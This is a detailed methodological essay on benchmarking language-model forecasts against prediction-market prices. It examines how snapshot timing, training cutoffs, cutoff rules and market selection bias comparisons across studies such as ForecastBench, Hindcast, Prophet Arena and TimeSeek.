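The freeze value is also out of date by the time forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved market questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the freeze value and 0.0767 for the crowd probability on the due date. If the crowd is calibrated and loses no information, the difference of 0.0076 equals the average squared movement over the ten days between the freeze and the due date, or a typical move of about nine percentage points. Under the paper's rules, FRI filled in a missing market forecast with the crowd probability on the due date, so leaving a question blank was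 better on average than copying the freeze value. Karger and colleagues admit that this may seem generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage from scraping the market sites. Entries must now cover at least 95% of the questions.

On questions with a deadline, a stale value tends to be too high if the event hasn't happened yet, because less time remains for it to happen. The round of 28 September 2025 included a question on whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by 30 September. About twelve days remained when FRI saved the freeze value, but only two when forecasts were due. If nothing had happened in the meantime, a small probability should have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier value, for example from 6% to 1%. A model that copied the freeze value would then be too high, and one that checked the live price or accounted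 for the days left would do better.

The answer may already be known even when the crowd value is recorded in advance. FRI removes questions that the platforms have resolved, but a market can stay open after the news, and the deciding event can happen during the ten-day gap. About half of the resolved market forecasts are on questions where the crowd was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Many of these are probably genuine long shots, but a system with a search engine could look up the answer to any that were already decided, as with Levy's ceasefire question. FRI could reduce the problem by reporting separate scores for questions where the crowd was between 10% and 90% on the due date, the range that Afifi and colleagues use.

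## Closing prices against earlier prices

A researcher who tests models on resolved markets, rather than on open ones as ForecastBench does, has to choose which past price to compare the models against. The closing price, the last one before trading ends, is the easiest to find. It is also usually the most accurate price the market ever had, so it is hard to beat for a model whose information stops earlier.

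### Two yardsticks for 15 models

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven of the Sorbonne scored 15 language models on 208 Manifold questions and compared them with a closing price and an earlier one. The questions resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, and each had at least 75 traders. The models couldn't search the web, and their training data ended between March 2023 and August 2025.

The closing price had a Brier score of 0.098, while the average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.266, or 2.72 times as much. Douven calls this comparison unfair to the models, so he also looked up the market price at each model's training cutoff. The models' scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the scores of those earlier prices, and 1.95 times on average. He concludes that the traders' advantage comes from pooling what many people know, not merely from having newer information.

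The ratios make the market look more impressive than it was. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is 2.55 times the closing price's score but still better than any of the 15 models. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.273.

Differences between scores are more informative than ratios here. GPT-5.4 Mini, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.328. The market scored 0.204 with its prices from that month and 0.098 at the close. The gap between the model and the market was 0.124 when both had information from the same time, and using the closing price nearly doubles it to 0.230. The additional 0.106 comes from what traders learned after September 2024.

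Comparing models with a constant forecast avoids the need to choose a price and a snapshot date. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions and used the share that resolved Yes as the constant. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 and the constant scored 0.216. The same model scored 0.284 on Douven's questions, so raw scores from different question sets are weak evidence of a model's ability. Beating the constant only means that a model is better than a forecaster who ignores the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, without market prices, they can't tell how much better a forecaster could have done.

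### Rebuilding the earlier prices

Manifold records every bet and its time. For each market and model, Douven took the price immediately after the last bet placed by midnight UTC at the training cutoff. Developers state cutoffs only by month, so he used the first day of the month. Even if the last bet was three weeks old by then, he used its price, which is what anyone visiting the site that day would have seen.

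Some markets had no bets by the cutoff, often because they hadn't been created yet. Douven used the opening price for these, which the market's creator sets and which is 50% by default. But someone who opens a market a year after a model's cutoff has seen a year of news that isn't in the model's training data, so this price can be a late snapshot. Douven points out that using it may favour the market. He used opening prices for about 55 markets (26%) for the four models with the earliest cutoffs, and for about 13 markets at the latest cutoff. He gives a single figure for cutoffs from March 2023 to June 2024, although the number should fall with later cutoffs as more markets open.

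To check whether this mattered, Douven dropped, for each model, all markets whose price was the same at every cutoff up to that model's. A market with no bets before June 2024 stays at its opening price at every cutoff up to that date, so this test removes every market without bets. It also removes some markets that had bets but showed the same price at each cutoff. Mistral 7B has the earliest cutoff, so there was no earlier price to compare with, and he applied the December 2023 test to it instead.

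The market stayed ahead of every model. The ratios now ranged from 1.40 to 2.68 and averaged 1.94. The oldest models gained the most from the change, and Mistral's ratio fell from 1.80 to 1.50. So the late opening prices may have made the market look better against the oldest models, but they don't explain its lead.

### Questions that were already over

This check doesn't address a larger problem with the newest models. Douven gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and 156 of the 208 questions had resolved by then. For those questions, the last bet before the cutoff was also the last bet overall, so the "matched-time" price is the closing price.

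| Date of the price | Questions already resolved | Market's Brier score, all questions | Later improvement per open question (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.12 |
| September 2024 | 27 | 0.204 | 0.12 |
| November 2024 | 44 | 0.165 | 0.08 |
| January 2025 | 92 | 0.142 | 0.08 |
| July 2025 | 153 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| August 2025 | 156 | 0.132 | 0.14 |
| Close | 208 | 0.098 | – |

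The last column isn't from the paper. It assumes that only forecasts on open questions could still improve. In August 2025, for example, the squared errors added up to 208 × 0.132 = 27.5, compared with 208 × 0.098 = 20.4 at the close. Dividing the difference by the 52 questions still open gives 0.14.

This column has no clear downward trend. On every date, the prices of questions that were still open scored about 0.1 Brier points worse than the closing prices of the same questions. The market's overall score improves down the table mainly because a growing share of its prices are closing prices.

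The comparison with the newest models therefore mostly tests memory. The training data of a model with an August 2025 cutoff may include the result of a question that resolved in January 2025. Douven correctly argues that this can only help the models, but it also means that the market's lead on those questions isn't a lead in forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and for 44% of the later ones.

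The cutoff is also uncertain. Li and colleagues list January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, five months later than Douven does. If they are right, the matched-time price for this model should also be five months later. Douven compares the average of all 15 models with the market price from August 2025, which is too late for Mistral, whose training data ended more than two years earlier.

The fairest comparison in the study is probably the one for September 2024, when 181 of the 208 questions were still open. Three OpenAI models share that cutoff, and their scores were 1.61 to 1.71 times the market's. That supports Douven's view that the traders knew more than the models at the same date. But the market's score of 0.204 was not much better than the score from answering 50% to every question.

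The closing prices are also weak evidence that some of the answers were already public. A calibrated price p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The closing prices had a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so if they were calibrated, their expected score would be 0.53 − 0.53² − 0.30², or about 0.16. Their actual score was 0.098, which means that the outcomes agreed with the prices more often than they would with calibrated prices. This would happen if traders learned the result, pushed the price to 85% and stopped because there was little play money left to win. Overly cautious traders would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations could be told apart only by checking when the news came out.

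### Accuracy by hours before resolution

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by the number of hours left before resolution, which varies the date more finely than training cutoffs do. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes 20 new events a day from Kalshi, a real-money US prediction market. A search agent based on GPT-4o collects news about each event, and every model receives the same news and the current market price.

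Each model forecasts an event several times, with each later forecast made halfway between the previous one and the close. If the first is 16 days before the close, the next are 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before it, and so on down to a minimum gap. Because the forecasts are live, the benchmark can schedule them only by a closing time known in advance.

Both the models and the market became more accurate as resolution approached. Several of the leading models had better Brier scores than the market long before resolution, but the market overtook them as it neared and was the most accurate forecaster in the final hours. The Berkeley system had shown a similar pattern on its validation questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at drawing on broad knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster when news breaks.

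The models could see the market's price, so a model that scored better than the market at long range may have made a small correction to that price instead of reaching a good forecast independently. On a sample of 100 events, models that received only market data did nearly as well as those that also received news.

The market's late lead is partly due to traders being able to watch some events live. Sport accounts for 76% of the events, and some markets stay open during the game. An hour before a match ends, the price already reflects most of it, while a model has only the articles that the search agent found. The mix of events may also change with the lead time. An event that joins the benchmark two days before it ends contributes only to the scores from those two days, so some of the improvement could come from easier events.

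Yang and colleagues also describe the models as too conservative, because the models gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that happened. However, they plotted only markets that resolved Yes. On those markets, even a calibrated forecaster will give lower probabilities on average than the traders if it has less information than they do.

The main results exclude every forecast from the last three hours before resolution, which leaves 1,367 events. The scores are below, and the first two have a margin of error of 0.006.

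| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 |
| Market price | 0.187 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 |

GPT-5 and the market are too close to tell which is more accurate, but the result depends on which events are included. In an earlier version of the data, GPT-5 led the market by 0.009. When the team reduced the share of sports events to a quarter, GPT-5's lead grew to 0.021, but only 152 events remained and the margins of error were about 0.015.

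Some more recent models have slightly outperformed market prices. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket events with the price at the same moment. The forecasts came from 18 models, counting some more than once with different prompts. On a quadratic score closely related to the Brier score, five of the 18 beat the price, by between 0.003 and 0.008. The other 13 fell short, the worst by 0.034.

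A comparison with closing prices would hide leads this small. In Douven's data, the price of an open question improved by about 0.1 between the model's cutoff and the close, more than ten times the best lead over the market here. Many of his markets ran for months, so the effect on short Kalshi markets is probably smaller. Even so, a small fraction of that improvement would put all five winners behind the market.

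### Leaving out the last hours

Yang and colleagues justify the three-hour rule by arguing that very late forecasts depend on access to live news, which their benchmark keeps the same for all models. The rule is sensible for a football match, and a live forecaster could follow it because everyone knows roughly when a match ends. But when the question is whether a minister will resign by Friday, nobody can tell that it is three hours from resolving until it has resolved.

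Applying the rule afterwards therefore removes some questions because of their answers. Suppose a question has 24 hours left and a 50% chance of resolving Yes, and the event is equally likely to happen in every hour that the question stays open. About 8% of such questions resolve Yes within the first three hours. If a researcher drops the opening forecasts on those questions, only 45% of the rest resolve Yes, and a forecaster who correctly said 50% appears to have overestimated the chance. The effect is negligible when the deadline is 100 days away.

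Listed closing times can also cause the opposite problem, where a forecast comes too late. If an event ends at noon but its market is listed as closing at midnight, a forecast scheduled for three hours before the close comes nine hours after the result. A researcher could avoid this by excluding every event whose listed close is more than an hour after its true resolution. A live forecaster could not apply that rule, because it requires knowing in advance when the event will end.

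The one-hour rule would also badly skew a set of deadline questions. Half of the 100-day questions in the earlier example resolve Yes, almost all of them well before the deadline. Excluding every question that ended more than an hour early would remove nearly all the Yes questions. Fewer than one in 3,000 of the remaining questions would resolve Yes, and a model that always answered 0% would look almost perfect. The rule does less harm with matches and elections, where an early finish usually reveals little about who won.

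It is better to drop only the forecasts made after the result was known, as the "if still open" rules do, and to keep the earlier forecasts on the same event.

In a live trading test, Gu and colleagues filtered Kalshi markets by their listed closing date, which is known in advance. Their agent, based on Gemini 3, considered a market only if its listed close was between 2 and 14 days away. They chose the upper limit to avoid tying up money for long. The lower limit excludes markets in the last two days before their listed close, but an event could still end early or a market could stay open after the result. The agent turned $200 into $361 in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so the test is better evidence that the method can run than that it forecasts well.

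### A late price as opponent and as answer

A price that moves after news breaks isn't leakage. Suppose that on Monday a model gives a team a 60% chance of winning on Saturday, while the market price is 50%. On Saturday the team plays very well in the first half, the price rises to 90%, and the team wins. Both prices may have been excellent forecasts given what was known at the time.

If a researcher compares the model's Monday forecast with Saturday's price, the model scores 0.16 and the market 0.01, so the model appears far worse than the traders. But the model did better than Monday's price, which scored 0.25. Comparing a model with a later price therefore makes it look worse than it is. Giving the model a later price as an input has the opposite effect.

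Saturday's price can still be a useful substitute for the outcome, as in ForecastBench's provisional scores. The squared distance from Saturday's price is 0.09 for the model's forecast and 0.16 for Monday's price, so the model again scores better.

Traders make this comparison whenever they sell before a market resolves. Gu and colleagues study a strategy that bets in proportion to the gap between the forecast *f* and the current price *m*. If the trader buys 2(f − m) shares and their value later becomes *v*, the profit before fees is

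2(f − m)(v − m) = (m − v)² − (f − v)² + (f − m)²

The value *v* can be the outcome or a later price. In the example, the trader buys 0.2 shares at $0.50 each and sells them at half-time at $0.90 each, making a profit of $0.08. The right-hand side gives the same amount, 0.16 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.08.

A trading test can't use a market price from the wrong date, because a trader can only buy at the current price. But profit depends on more than accuracy. The last term, (f − m)², is never negative, so a trader who often disagrees with the market can make money with forecasts that are slightly less accurate than the price. With one of Gu and colleagues' prompts, GPT-5.5 had a simulated return of 17% even though it scored 0.006 worse than the market, a gap that may be due to chance.

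## Snapshots placed by a market's closing date or lifespan

Douven took his earlier prices from the dates of the models' training cutoffs. Other researchers base the snapshot date on the market's lifespan, for example the day before it closes or halfway between its opening and its end. A market can have more than one end date, and the risk of leaking the outcome depends on which one they use.

### One cutoff for the posts and the price

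Hindcast, a benchmark from July 2026, tests models on resolved Polymarket markets using a fixed archive of posts from 20 Reddit forums that ends on 31 January 2026. Each market has a single cutoff. The model may read only posts written before the cutoff, and its forecast is compared with the market price at that moment, so the snapshot and the forecast always have the same date.

The database enforces the cutoff for the posts. It stores them in 25 monthly blocks. If a market's cutoff is 10 November 2025, a search opens only the blocks up to November, and a second filter then checks the date of each post. The model has five tools, which search the archive, fetch a post or a comment, list the comments under a post, and list an author's recent writing. All five apply the same filter, which also excludes later comments on earlier posts. For example, a post from October may have comments from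 December that report the result. The prompt also includes an instruction not to use later information, but the filter works whether or not the model follows it.

Hindcast ranks posts by how close their meaning is to the query, which mostly keeps later events from influencing the search results. A small amount of leakage may remain, because the team selected posts for the archive partly by engagement, and a post can attract votes after its prediction comes true.

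The models are unlikely to remember the answers. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and most of the markets closed after January 2026.

### The day before which close?

Hindcast sets the cutoff to the day before the market's close or to the end of the archive, whichever is earlier. But a Polymarket market has two dates that a researcher could call its close. Polymarket's *Market Details* lists an end date, which is part of the market's expected schedule, and a separate closing time, which is blank while the market is open. Dune, which republishes blockchain data in searchable tables, warns that the end date is "Not the resolution time". When Polymarket publishes only a day, Dune's table gives the time as midnight UTC, so counting back 24 hours from it can land a day earlier than intended.

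Suppose a deadline market has an end date of 20 January, but the event happens on 5 January and the market closes on the 6th. A cutoff one day before the end date falls on 19 January, two weeks after the event, when any Reddit thread on the subject will give the answer. A cutoff one day before the closing time falls on 5 January, but that date depends on when the event happened.

Most of Hindcast's markets avoid both problems because they closed after the archive ends on 31 January 2026. The rule gives them all that date as their cutoff, whichever end date it uses, and a date shared by so many markets reveals nothing about how any one of them resolved. The median gap between cutoff and close is 23 days. The team lists the archive's early end as a limitation because it rules out tests of long-range forecasting, but this cutoff leaks less than one set on the day before close.

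### What the posts add

The team tested each model on 216 markets, five times with access to the archive of posts and five times without. Access lowered the average Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B did best, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318. The team suspects that its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the posts.

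Most of the improvement in accuracy came from markets where Qwen3-32B rated the posts it found as strong evidence. On those markets, 79% of its forecasts were on the right side of 50% with the archive, compared with 66% without it. Where it rated the evidence as weak, the figures were 71% and 68%.

Some of the gain in Brier score may come from the prompt rather than the posts. The model gets a short instruction to predict the probability when it runs without retrieval, and a much longer prompt when it runs with retrieval. In the longer prompt, the model is asked to classify the question, start from a typical probability for that class (0.05 to 0.20 for a narrow numerical range, for example) and make large changes only if the evidence clearly favours one side. An overconfident model would probably score better with this prompt even without any posts. Running the long prompt with an empty evidence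 report would show how much of the gain comes from the posts.

Llama-3.1-8B's results are a reason for that check. Retrieval moved 64 of its forecasts from the wrong side of 50% to the right side and 91 the other way, yet its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230. The team attributes the improvement to the model's wrong forecasts becoming less extreme. Across the eight models with detailed logs, the moves in each direction almost cancel out, with three more forecasts moving to the wrong side than to the right.

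Hindcast's design also calls for a comparison with the market price at the cutoff, but neither the main results table nor the appendix lists a Brier score for the market. The appendix scores every model in every run, but only against the outcomes, so it isn't clear whether 0.179 is close to the market's score. Calculating it would require only the prices and the outcomes, although a market that opened in February has no price for 31 January.

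Even with that score, the forecasters being compared would not be equally informed. The team describes the price as a human forecast based on the same past information. The dates do match, but traders can read far more than 20 Reddit forums.

### Choosing markets whose posts were right

Before testing, the team selected markets whose earlier Reddit posts supported the side that won. Every post predates the cutoff, so no single forecast contains later information. But nobody can make this selection in real time, because it requires knowing which side won.

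Suppose Reddit posts point to the right answer in 50 of 100 markets and the wrong answer in the other 50, so they are useless as a guide. If a researcher drops 25 of the markets where the posts were wrong, 75 remain, and a model that follows the posts is right on 50 of them, or 67%. A model without access to the posts stays at 50%. The apparent benefit of retrieval is 17 points, about twice the increase in Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy, from 64.6% to 72.8%.

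Hindcast's selection can't have been very strict, because many misleading posts remain. Retrieval hurt forecasts most in entertainment, where nearly all the markets ask whether a song will top the Billboard chart and nearly all resolve No. Models without the archive usually predicted No. Models with it retrieved posts from fans predicting success, treated them as evidence and changed correct answers to wrong ones. A strict selection would have removed these markets. Still, the published gains probably overstate what Reddit would add to an unselected set of markets, by an unknown amount.

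The selection would also affect a comparison with the market price. Traders may have ignored Reddit's enthusiasm in some of the excluded markets, where the price would have beaten a model that relied on it. Selecting markets by the number of relevant posts before the cutoff, whichever side they support, would be safer. The team could also measure the effect directly by running its models on the excluded markets.

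### A sweep through each market's life

The team also tested whether its results depend on how late in a market's life the cutoff falls. It evaluated two models with the cutoff at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the time from each market's opening to its resolution. The table gives their Brier scores.

| Cutoff | Ministral-8B, no posts | Ministral-8B, with posts | Qwen3-8B, no posts | Qwen3-8B, with posts |
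|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.216 |
| 50% | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| 75% | 0.281 | 0.249 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.215 |

The scores hardly change. The team concludes that the models get most of Reddit's useful information from the early posts, and that the main results don't depend on the choice of cutoff.

A simpler explanation is that the archive ends too early. For example, a market that opened on 1 December 2025 and resolved on 23 February 2026 has cutoffs on 22 December, 12 January, 2 February and 23 February. The last two are both after the final post in the archive, so the model can read the same posts at 75% as at 100%. If the sweep uses the same 216 markets as the main test, most of them resolved after the archive ended, and moving the cutoff to 100% adds few posts or none. Repeating the sweep on markets that resolved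 before 31 January would be a better test. Some posts available at the 100% cutoff should then report the result, and the scores should improve sharply.

The resolution date is also unknown while a market is open, and a cutoff set at a fraction of a deadline market's realised life can reveal the answer to a model that has the right dates. Hindcast's prompts contain the question, the resolution criteria and the cutoff date, and the criteria of a deadline market normally state the deadline. These two dates are enough at the 100% cutoff. If that cutoff falls on the deadline, the answer is almost certainly No, and if it falls weeks earlier, the event must have happened. At the 25% cutoff, the model would also need the opening date, which the prompt doesn't supply separately, though the criteria sometimes mention it.

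These two models weren't trained on the markets or told how the team chose the cutoffs, but the 100% cutoff could still help them. A sensible forecaster lowers the probability of an event as its deadline approaches, and in this sample the deadline markets closest to their deadlines are the ones that resolve No. Without posts, neither model did better at 100% than at 25%. Either they made little use of the dates, or the sample contains few deadline markets. A stronger model, or one trained on snapshots chosen this way, could do much better because the cutoff date leaks the outcome.

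### The same fractions, scored against the price

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) used a similar design and found large changes over a market's life. They tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at 1, 25, 50, 75 and 99% of the time from opening to close. They hid the market price from the models and used it as the benchmark at each point. Their skill score is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the price. The table lists three of the ten models, all with web search.

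| Model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price just after the opening. At 99% of the market's lifespan, all ten did much worse than the price, and Claude's Brier score was 1.83 times the market's.

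This is consistent with Hindcast's flat sweep, because Hindcast measured the models' own scores, not their scores relative to the market. Suppose a model's Brier score stays at 0.17 while the market's falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The model's skill score then drops from +0.15 to −0.70. Lee and colleagues don't report the market's Brier score separately at each point, so we can't tell how much of the decline they found comes from more accurate market prices.

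Their results on web search do differ from Hindcast's. On average, search raised the skill score by 0.06 at the 1% point and by about 1.2 at the 99% point. The market's own score falls as its forecasts improve, which inflates the second figure, but that score would have to fall to a twentieth of its early value to explain the whole difference. Late searches can find news that arrived during the market's life, which Hindcast's archive often lacks. They may also return results from after the forecast date, because the team relied on a date filter and such filters let some later results through.

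The models' early wins over the price may reflect knowledge of later events. The team included only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest stated training cutoff among the ten models, to keep the models from remembering outcomes. But half of the markets lasted at least 89 days, and the longest lasted 337. Many of the early checkpoints must therefore fall before October 2025, and a model with a late training cutoff could have learned about months of news that traders hadn't seen when they set the price. GPT-5.2 beat the price at the 1% point by more without web search (+0.125) than with it. It may have remembered later events, or the price may have been poor after about a day or less of trading. Requiring every checkpoint to fall after the training cutoff would separate the two explanations.

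Lee and colleagues don't specify whether their formula uses the scheduled or the actual close. The price comparison is matched in time either way, but if the formula uses actual closing dates, the checkpoints of deadline markets would still depend on the outcome.

### Models trained on trading histories

The benchmark of 120 resolved Polymarket markets mentioned earlier, ten from each of 12 subjects, trains nine machine-learning models on outcomes, so they can learn what the dates reveal about the results. The models get the trading history up to 20% or 50% of the way through a market's life, or up to 24 hours before its end. All three cutoffs depend on the actual end date, because the team defines the end as settlement, when the answer becomes final on the blockchain.

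The team trained the models on the 84 markets that settled first, used the next 18 to choose settings and tested on the last 18. The latest price before the cutoff, used as a forecast without any model, had the lowest Brier score (0.162) and log loss (0.474). The best scores among the trained models were 0.173 and 0.522. The price's Brier score was 0.203 at the 20% cutoff, 0.170 at the 50% cutoff and 0.114 a day before settlement.

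Some of the models may have received the information they needed to exploit the cutoffs, because the inputs to the simpler ones include the time remaining. If that means the time to settlement, it could not have been known at the cutoff. If it means the time to the scheduled end, it can still reveal the outcome, most clearly at the last cutoff. At that point, a deadline market that runs to its deadline has about one day left, while one that ended early with a Yes has more.

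The trained models did worse than the price, so they can't have gained much from these clues. They may have had too few examples to learn from, since there were 84 training markets and an unknown number of those were deadline markets. But one of the simpler models, a small neural network, ranked Yes markets above No markets slightly better than the price did (AUROC 0.827 versus 0.804). Retraining it without the time remaining as an input would show whether its advantage came from the dates.

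The price's lead is also uncertain. With only 18 test markets, the 95% interval for the price's Brier score runs from 0.099 to 0.231, which contains the scores of most of the trained models. The share of Yes answers also fell from 52% in the training markets to 33% in the test markets, so a model that had learned the first figure would give probabilities that were too high on average. This may be why a network that took individual trades as input was on the right side of 50% more often than the price (80% compared with 70%) but had a worse Brier score (0.199).

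The team could repeat the test with cutoffs based on the scheduled end, because its database stores that date separately from settlement. For the market on Donald Trump winning the 2024 presidential election, for example, the database lists a scheduled end of noon UTC on 5 November 2024 and settlement a day later. But some of the scheduled dates may be revised ones. The collection program overwrites market records when Polymarket changes them, and the team cautions that the stored values describe each market as it was when retrieved, which was September 2026 for the Trump market.

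## Dating the news behind a price movement

To confirm that a snapshot predates the evidence, a researcher needs to know when the public learned the answer. The platforms don't record that date, and neither a market's scheduled end nor its settlement date shows it. In *ForesightFlow*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to estimate it for hundreds of Polymarket markets. He was looking for insider trading, which also required the last price from before the news.

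### A score for early price movement

His information leakage score is the share of a market's total price movement that came before the news:

score = (price at the news date − opening price) / (outcome − opening price)

The outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A score of 0 means the price had no net movement before the news, and a score of 1 means it had already reached the outcome. The score is negative if the price had moved away from the outcome.

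One market asked whether the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak would be named in newly released files on Jeffrey Epstein. According to Nechepurenko, the price opened at 0.17 and was 0.643 on 18 December 2025, when members of a congressional committee released photographs, including one of Barak. The market resolved Yes, so the score is (0.643 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17) = 0.57.

He treats scores as meaningful only if the market opened between 0.10 and 0.90, because tiny movements produce large scores outside that range. A similar market opened at 0.94, reached 0.996 and resolved Yes, so its score is 0.056/0.060 = 0.93.

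Even within that range, a high score doesn't prove that anyone had inside knowledge, because prices also respond to polls and other public evidence. Suppose many markets open at 50% and public evidence raises them all to 80% before the deciding news. If that price is calibrated, four-fifths of the markets resolve Yes and score 0.6, and the rest resolve No and score −0.6. A developer who cleaned this dataset by dropping every score above 0.5 would keep only the markets that resolved No. The score depends on the outcome, so it's unsafe as a filter for training data.

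### Counting back from resolution

Nechepurenko planned to take the news date from the article that people cite when they settle a Polymarket market. If there was none, he would search GDELT, a database of world news, and in difficult cases ask a language model with web search. He could not use the first source for the markets he cared about because Polymarket had settled them itself without recording a link. The links for other markets mostly led to data feeds such as sports results. For the pilot study, he therefore assumed that the news came 24 hours before resolution.

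His database lists 911,237 markets, of which 865,725 had resolved. About 11,200 of these concerned military action, company announcements or regulatory decisions and had at least $50,000 in trading. A keyword classifier found a datable event in 1,145 of them, and he could calculate scores for 725, fewer than one in a thousand of the markets listed. He then recalculated the scores assuming later news dates.

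| Assumed news date | Markets scored | Median score | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours before resolution | 725 | −0.084 | 15.2% |
| 6 hours before | 592 | −0.134 | 11.0% |
| 2 hours before | 316 | −0.332 | 0% |
| 1 hour before | 221 | −0.350 | 0% |

Nechepurenko describes the findings as negative. He had expected more early movement in these markets than in a control group of mostly sports markets, but 21.4% of the control group had positive scores. He blames the 24-hour rule. A football match ends shortly before its market resolves, so the price from a day earlier predates the result. But a court ruling or an election result may be public for days before the market resolves, in which case the price from a day earlier already reflects it.

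Dating the news too late is worse than dating it too early, because it lets through snapshots that already reflect the outcome. Suppose a regulator announces a decision on Monday and the market resolves on Friday. The 24-hour rule dates the news to Thursday, so a snapshot from Wednesday passes the check even though the price has been at 99% since Monday. Dating the news too early only makes the researcher discard some usable snapshots.

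In the Barak market, the rule dated the news to 22 December, almost four days after the release of the photographs. The score hardly changed, because the price was about the same on both dates. Between those dates, the price dropped to 0.22 and recovered while traders argued over whether a photograph counted as a file. The wrong date also made some traders look suspicious. Of the 15 accounts that seemed to have bought before the news, eight made their first trade after the photographs were public.

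### Settlement delays and retroactive closing

No fixed number of hours before resolution works for every market. Polymarket explains that anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and loses the bond if the proposal is wrong or premature, so proposers have a reason to wait until the answer is clear. If nobody objects, the market resolves about two hours after the proposal, but a disputed settlement takes four to six days in total. Trading continues until the market resolves, so a market whose outcome is already decided, like the one in Levy's data, can still have a price.

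The two-hour wait also varies. UMA, the system that settles these markets, accepts some sports results after about 15 minutes, while its reviewers can extend the wait for complicated geopolitical questions, with no fixed limit. Political markets, where news is hardest to date, can therefore have the longest delays.

Metaculus may close a question retroactively, for example when it asks whether a rocket launch will succeed. The crowd history then ends before the launch, so a researcher can safely use its last entry.

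For deadline questions, the same practice causes a bias. In the earlier example with a constant daily chance, a question with ten days left has a 6.7% chance of resolving Yes. Suppose that when the event happens, the site deletes every forecast from the week before it. A forecast made with ten days left then counts only if nothing happens in the next seven, and 2.1% of the forecasts that count are on questions that resolve Yes. Forecasters would get the best scores by answering 2.1%, although the true chance is 6.7%. That is why Metaculus ignores retroactive closing in such cases, even if the question's text calls for it. But a researcher who trims downloaded crowd histories this way will recreate the bias.

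In an older draft of its policy, Metaculus advised authors to close deadline questions between half and two-thirds of the way to the resolution date. It has since dropped that advice, but the last crowd forecast on an old question may date from long before its deadline.

### One market from event to settlement

A companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026), follows a single market through these stages. The market was on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. A language model dated the event to 3 April, when US special forces entered the country in connection with the rescue of an F-15E crew. The market resolved Yes on 9 April, shortly after midnight UTC.

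The published prices are probably those of No shares rather than Yes shares, so the table subtracts them from 100% to get the price of Yes. They fall to almost zero after the event, and Nechepurenko concludes that traders had expected the market to resolve No. But NexusFi, a website for traders, listed the market at 99.9% Yes while its settlement was in dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Published daily average | Probable price of Yes | Stage |
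|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 0.46 | 54% | Market opens |
| 29 March | 0.34 | 66% | Before the event |
| 3 April | 0.26 | 74% | Estimated date of the event |
| 4 April | 0.17 | 83% | Traders unsure whether the event counts |
| 5 April | 0.015 | 98.5% | Answer almost settled |
| 8 April | 0.002 | 99.8% | Last full day before resolution |
| 9 April | 0.001 | 99.9% | Market resolves Yes |

NexusFi isn't a strong source, but the pilot results suggest the same mistake. An hour before resolution, most prices should be close to the outcome and most scores close to 1, yet none of the 221 scores was positive. Using No prices would explain this. If a market opens at 74% Yes and resolves Yes, the price of No falls from 0.26 to about zero, and the formula gives (0 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = −0.35, the median in the pilot.

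The pilot contains at least one other error. Nechepurenko reports a score of −4.241 for the Barak market with the news dated six hours before resolution. The market opened at 0.17, so even a fall to zero would give a score of only −0.17/0.83 = −0.20. The figures in the worked example above may therefore be wrong too, although its arithmetic is right.

With the corrected prices, the Iran market shows how the resolution-based rule fails. The rule dates the news to 24 hours before resolution, which is 8 April. A snapshot from 7 April would therefore pass the check, although the price had already been close to 100% for two days. The corrected score rose from −0.34 at the estimated time of the event to 0.99 an hour before resolution, and almost all of the movement towards the outcome came in those six days.

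### Dates from a language model

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a larger study, used language models to date the events themselves. Of the initial 12,708 markets, 1,151 reached the dating stage. The models returned dates for 490 of these, and Nechepurenko accepted 442, normally requiring at least two sources to agree.

He attributes most of the failures to events that have no single date, such as long negotiations. Many of the markets may also have resolved No because the event never happened. In the pilot, 71% of the markets that the classifier marked as having a datable event resolved No.

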